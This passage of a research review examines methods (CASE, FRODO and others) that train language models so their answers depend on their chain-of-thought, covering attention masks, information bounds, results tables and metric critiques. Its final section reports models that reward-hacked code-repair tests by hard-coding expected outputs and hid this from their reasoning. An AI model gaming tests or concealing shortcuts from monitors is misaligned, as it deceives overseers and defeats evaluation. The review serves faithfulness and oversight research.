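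After training, CASE adds an attention mask. The model writes its reasoning normally, but while it writes the answer, the mask prevents the answer tokens from attending to the question tokens. The weight that token i gives to token j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(Aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Aᵢₖ)

where A is a score that the model computes for each pair of tokens. CASE sets this score to minus infinity whenever i is an answer token and j is a question token, which makes the weight zero. It does this in every layer.

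*How Do Humans Write Code?* (2024) used a similar mask to train models that reason in words and then write a program. The mask hides the question while the model writes the program, but leaves the text's first four tokens visible because models attend heavily to opening tokens. Training starts and ends without the mask, to match normal use. CASE instead trains with normal attention and adds the mask afterwards, so the model has no chance to adapt to it.

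### What the proofs establish

Wang and colleagues link the losses to mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the dataset with empty questions, they prove that

I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log r(y | x)]

where r is any predictor that sees only the reasoning. In words, if such a predictor gives the right answers high probability, the reasoning must contain information about them. A similar bound covers the counterfactual reasoning, with the question held fixed:

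I(X; Y | Z) ≥ H(Y | Z) + E[log r(y | z, x)]

Suppose each question appears twice, once with each answer. A predictor that ignores the reasoning does best by giving each answer a probability of 0.5, which gives an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. H(Y | Z) is also 0.69, so the bound is zero. A predictor that always follows the reasoning has a loss of zero, which raises the bound to 0.69.

These bounds describe the training data. DeepSeek set how much the reasoning reveals about the answers when it wrote the text, and a lower loss only brings the bound closer to that amount. The bounds relate to the model because it can't fit both answers to a question without using the reasoning in some way, though copying the option from a last line that names it would be enough.

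Wang and colleagues use the KL divergence to bound the question's remaining influence, and this bound is less closely connected to the training. They can't compute the bound directly, so they train the model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue.

The masking proposition is about the model itself:

p(y | z, h) = p(y | h)

Here h stands for the hidden states at the reasoning tokens. Once these states are fixed, the question can't affect the answer. But as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the states already contain information about the question, and the mask doesn't remove it. The proposition therefore doesn't establish p(y | z, x) = p(y | x), where x is the visible text.

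The proposition also assumes that the mask covers the whole question, but on multiple-choice items the answer options stay visible. If the options come after the question, as in the paper's examples, their hidden states can contain information about the question too. The question can then affect the answer despite the mask, without going through the reasoning.

The Filler Tokens test, which replaces the reasoning with dots, provides a rough check. With the mask in place and no training, Llama-3.1-8B kept 39% of its ARC-Easy answers in this test. Random choice among four options would keep about 25%, and the wording of the options may reveal some answers, so the routes the mask leaves open probably carry little information here.

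*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a related result for Qwen3-235B, which did four-digit multiplication with filler, such as the digits of pi, before its answer. Preventing the filler tokens from attending to any earlier text changed accuracy by no more than one or two points. Real reasoning may carry more information from the question than filler does, because the model uses the question to write it.

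### Results and the contribution of each part

The table shows Wang and colleagues' results before and after CASE.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | CIE | CDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 → 94.4 | 0.962 → 0.976 | 0.358 → 0.002 |
| ARC-Easy | Qwen3-8B | 96.4 → 96.6 | 0.886 → 0.986 | 0.404 → 0.008 |
| ARC-Easy | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.6 → 87.4 | 0.798 → 0.982 | 0.426 → 0.014 |
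| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 86.2 → 86.8 | 0.972 → 0.984 | 0.324 → 0.008 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 91.8 → 90.8 | 0.904 → 0.986 | 0.382 → 0.028 |
| ARC-Challenge | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.8 → 74.8 | 0.856 → 0.972 | 0.410 → 0.044 |
| StrategyQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8 → 76.6 | 0.612 → 0.834 | 0.382 → 0.480 |
| StrategyQA | Qwen3-8B | 74.0 → 78.2 | 0.628 → 0.700 | 0.198 → 0.366 |
| StrategyQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.8 → 62.8 | 0.734 → 0.826 | 0.224 → 0.178 |
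| LogiQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 → 52.8 | 0.946 → 0.972 | 0.104 → 0.074 |
| LogiQA | Qwen3-8B | 52.0 → 54.6 | 0.960 → 0.960 | 0.202 → 0.136 |
| LogiQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.0 → 42.8 | 0.980 → 0.984 | 0.414 → 0.180 |

The CIE never fell, and accuracy fell only for Qwen on ARC-Challenge. The CDE almost disappeared on the two ARC datasets but rose for Llama and Qwen on StrategyQA.

Wang and colleagues also tested the training and the mask separately. These are Llama's results on ARC-Easy:

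| Version | Accuracy (%) | CIE | CDE | Filler Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 92.2 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.042 |
| Training only | 94.6 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.078 |
| Mask only | 93.4 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.610 |
| Both | 94.4 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.636 |

The mask accounts for most of the improvement. By itself, it reduced the number of answers that changed with the question from 179 to 9, while training by itself reduced it to 115. The mask also produced nearly all of the gain on Filler Tokens. With the question blocked and the reasoning replaced by dots, the model has little left to answer from, so many of its answers have to change. The masked model therefore needs its reasoning only because the mask blocks the question, its main alternative source of information.

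On StrategyQA, the mask works against the training. Each cell below gives the CIE, then the CDE.

| Model | Untuned | FRODO | CASE, training only | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.612, 0.382 | 0.994, 0.050 | 0.992, 0.226 | 0.834, 0.480 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.628, 0.198 | 0.962, 0.260 | 0.874, 0.172 | 0.700, 0.366 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.734, 0.224 | 0.984, 0.032 | 0.956, 0.082 | 0.826, 0.178 |

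For every model, adding the mask after training lowered the CIE and raised the CDE. FRODO did better than the full version of CASE on both effects. However, Qwen's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 65.8% with FRODO and rose to 78.2% with CASE.

### When a hidden question still changes the answer

If the CDE measures how much the answer depends on direct access to the question, hiding more of the question should lower the CDE. Wang and colleagues masked different shares of the question tokens for the trained Llama on StrategyQA. The table gives five of their eleven settings.

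| Share of question masked | Accuracy (%) | CIE | CDE | Filler Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.8 | 0.992 | 0.226 | 0.326 |
| 10% | 71.2 | 0.966 | 0.178 | 0.415 |
| 50% | 74.4 | 0.918 | 0.294 | 0.852 |
| 80% | 76.6 | 0.834 | 0.480 | 0.930 |
| 100% | 71.4 | 0.746 | 0.650 | 0.950 |

After a small initial fall, the CDE rose to 0.650. (The main results use 80%, which had the highest accuracy of all eleven settings. The settings on either side had 73.0% and 73.8%, so some of Llama's accuracy gain on this dataset may be luck.)

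Wang and colleagues argue that a model without direct access to the statement it has to judge is less able to keep the right true-or-false decision when the experimenter changes the text. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the fully masked model was still 71.4% accurate in ordinary runs, so it could usually judge the statement correctly without direct access to it.

Random sampling can't explain the result either. At that accuracy, two valid answers to the same item should differ at most 41% of the time (2 × 0.714 × 0.286), well below 65%.

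The hidden states are a better candidate. A model that can't attend to the statement may recover it from the states at the reasoning tokens. In the CDE test, the model presumably recomputes those states with the new question in view, so it would recover the new statement. The CDE would then be 0.59 if the model answered the new question as accurately as usual, and 0.71 if it always answered correctly. The measured value, 0.650, lies between the two. The falling CIE also fits, because a model that relies on information about the question in the states would more often keep its answer when the words of the reasoning contradict it. The mask may therefore have led the model to read the question through the states instead of directly.

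Output that is neither "true" nor "false" could also have raised the score. It probably inflated the Filler Tokens score too, since dots changed 499 of Qwen's 500 StrategyQA answers after CASE. It may also affect the masked CDE runs.

Deleting the question before the model answers should remove any direct effect, but the trained Llama still had a CDE of 0.202 on ARC-Easy, close to the 0.230 with the question in place. On ARC-Challenge, the CDE was 0.180 with the question deleted and 0.188 with it in place.

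Wang and colleagues explain that deletion does worse than masking overall because it forces the model to recompute the reasoning's states without the question, while masking preserves them. But this doesn't explain a CDE of 0.202, because once the question is deleted, the model should compute the same states whichever question the experimenter started with.

Sampling can explain only part of it, as calculated earlier. Changed answer options seem unlikely to explain the rest, because the masked runs also left the options visible and only one of 500 answers changed in those runs. A programming error may have deleted the original question but not the counterfactual one, which would explain why the scores are so close to those without deletion. This is a guess, but checking the experiment's code could confirm or rule it out, and would also show how the scoring handles invalid output.

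Until someone resolves this, a CDE of about 0.2 in this evaluation on the ARC datasets is poor evidence of a shortcut. The untuned models' higher scores probably include a real direct effect, but its size is uncertain.

### How strong the evidence for CASE is

DeepSeek writes both CASE's counterfactual training data and the reasoning for the CIE test, using the same prompt template. The training task is also almost the same as the test, because the model learns to give the other answer after counterfactual reasoning. A high CIE after training could therefore mean either that the model follows arguments in general or that it has learned to recognise how DeepSeek states a conclusion. Using a different rewriter for the test would help separate these explanations.

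Copying is a particular concern because it lowers the loss on all four datasets. An example from Wang and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell copying from faithful reasoning. FRODO's response to the water-cycle question mentions evaporation and precipitation, but its reasoning ends with "From the options D is the answer", and the model answers D, tectonic plates. Wang and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between reasoning and answer, but the answer matches the last line of the reasoning, even though that line doesn't follow from the rest.

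*Causal Consistency Regularization* (Shihab, 2025) describes a method for training models to be sensitive to their reasoning in mathematics, formal logic and code, where the operations are well defined and verifiable. It reports faithfulness gains of up to 70 percentage points over standard fine-tuning and 94.2% to 96.7% success in transferring between model families. Tests in these domains can depend less on one rewriter's style, but the results may not carry over to open-ended arguments.

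Wang and colleagues' main claim, an average improvement of 37% over the strongest competing method, uses a geometric mean of four scores:

Combined score = (Filler Tokens × Early Answering × CIE × (1 − CDE))^(1/4)

Of these scores, only Filler Tokens and Early Answering test whether the model needs its reasoning. In a geometric mean, doubling any score has the same effect, so large relative gains from a low starting point affect the combined score most. For Llama on ARC-Easy, the combined score rose nearly fourfold, from 0.165 to 0.646. Filler Tokens and Early Answering together contributed a factor of about 3.5, and the CIE and CDE together contributed about 1.1.

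The combined score can fall even when both causal effects improve. On StrategyQA, training alone raised Llama's CIE from 0.612 to 0.992 and lowered its CDE from 0.382 to 0.226. The combined score fell anyway, from 0.543 to 0.486, mainly because dots changed fewer answers. Reporting the four scores separately is more informative than combining them.

CASE also improved results on datasets it wasn't trained on. Over six combinations of model and unfamiliar dataset, its average combined score was 0.650, compared with 0.366 for the untuned models. Some or all of this gain may come from the mask, which needs no training and so should help on any similar dataset. After training on StrategyQA, Llama had a CIE of 0.964 and a CDE of 0.022 on ARC-Easy, while the mask alone gave 0.968 and 0.018. The R1 model is better evidence that the training transfers, because its CIE was 0.968 compared with 0.910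 for the mask alone, and its CDE was 0.026 compared with 0.064.

The more convincing reply is that training alone lowered the CDE in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, from an average of 0.32 to 0.17. The training data contains misleading cues and empty questions, but no counterfactual questions like those in the CDE test, so the models seem to have learned something more general than the training task. But fine-tuning may also have made their answers less random, which would lower the CDE by itself. Measuring the placebo rate before and after training would show how much this contributed to the drop.

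On Filler Tokens, training alone lowered the score in eight of the twelve combinations. The gains from training alone on tests it didn't target are therefore mostly limited to the CDE, and most of the other gains come from the mask.

### Learning to follow false steps

FRODO and CASE both teach a model to give a wrong answer when the reasoning leads to it. For example, if each tray holds 12 rolls but the reasoning contains 3 × 10 = 30, the counterfactual loss trains the model to answer 30. A model trained this way may become worse at catching errors, including its own. After training with CASE alone, counterfactual reasoning changed 497 of Llama's 500 answers on ARC-Easy, a dataset where Llama is normally right about 95% of the time.

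One defence of this training is that ordinary accuracy mostly held steady or improved. The counterfactual loss also covers only the answer tokens, so it doesn't directly discourage the model from writing a correction before it answers. Someone monitoring the model may also prefer a wrong answer with a visible mistake in the reasoning to a right answer that didn't come from the reasoning, because they can find and fix the mistake.

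Ordinary accuracy is a weak test of error correction, because most of the model's reasoning on easy datasets is already sound. Training a model to follow its reasoning could also make its answer easier to control for anyone who can insert text into that reasoning. Llama's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 92.2% to 81.4% with FRODO, which gives some reason for concern. The fall could have happened because the model answered faithfully after bad reasoning, or because the inference module was weak.

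A better test would repeat Kang and colleagues' count of openly corrected errors before and after training. Neither Paul and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a test.

### Making shortcuts visible

Other training methods focus on whether the reasoning reveals a shortcut. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* applies a mask like CASE's during reinforcement learning, but only while computing the updates to the model's weights, so the model has normal attention when in use. The paper also tests a gentler method, CoT Gradient, which lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight updates.

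In one experiment, small Gemma 3 models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. All versions learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the models almost never mentioned this in their reasoning. Training with the mask or CoT Gradient made them mention it much more often but didn't stop the cheating.

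In another of the paper's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics without hints and then given wrong hints at test time. The version trained with CoT Gradient followed the hints about as often as the ordinary version, but its reasoning at least implicitly reflected the hint in about 90% of those cases. The masks were not used in this experiment because they required too much computation, which grows with the square of the text's length.

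*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that helps a second model predict the first model's answers to altered inputs. In experiments with models of up to 235 billion parameters, this raised monitor accuracy on inputs with cues by 35 points, but improved predictions on more general counterfactuals by only 2 points. The gains occurred with cues that encourage a particular answer, but not with cues that discourage one.
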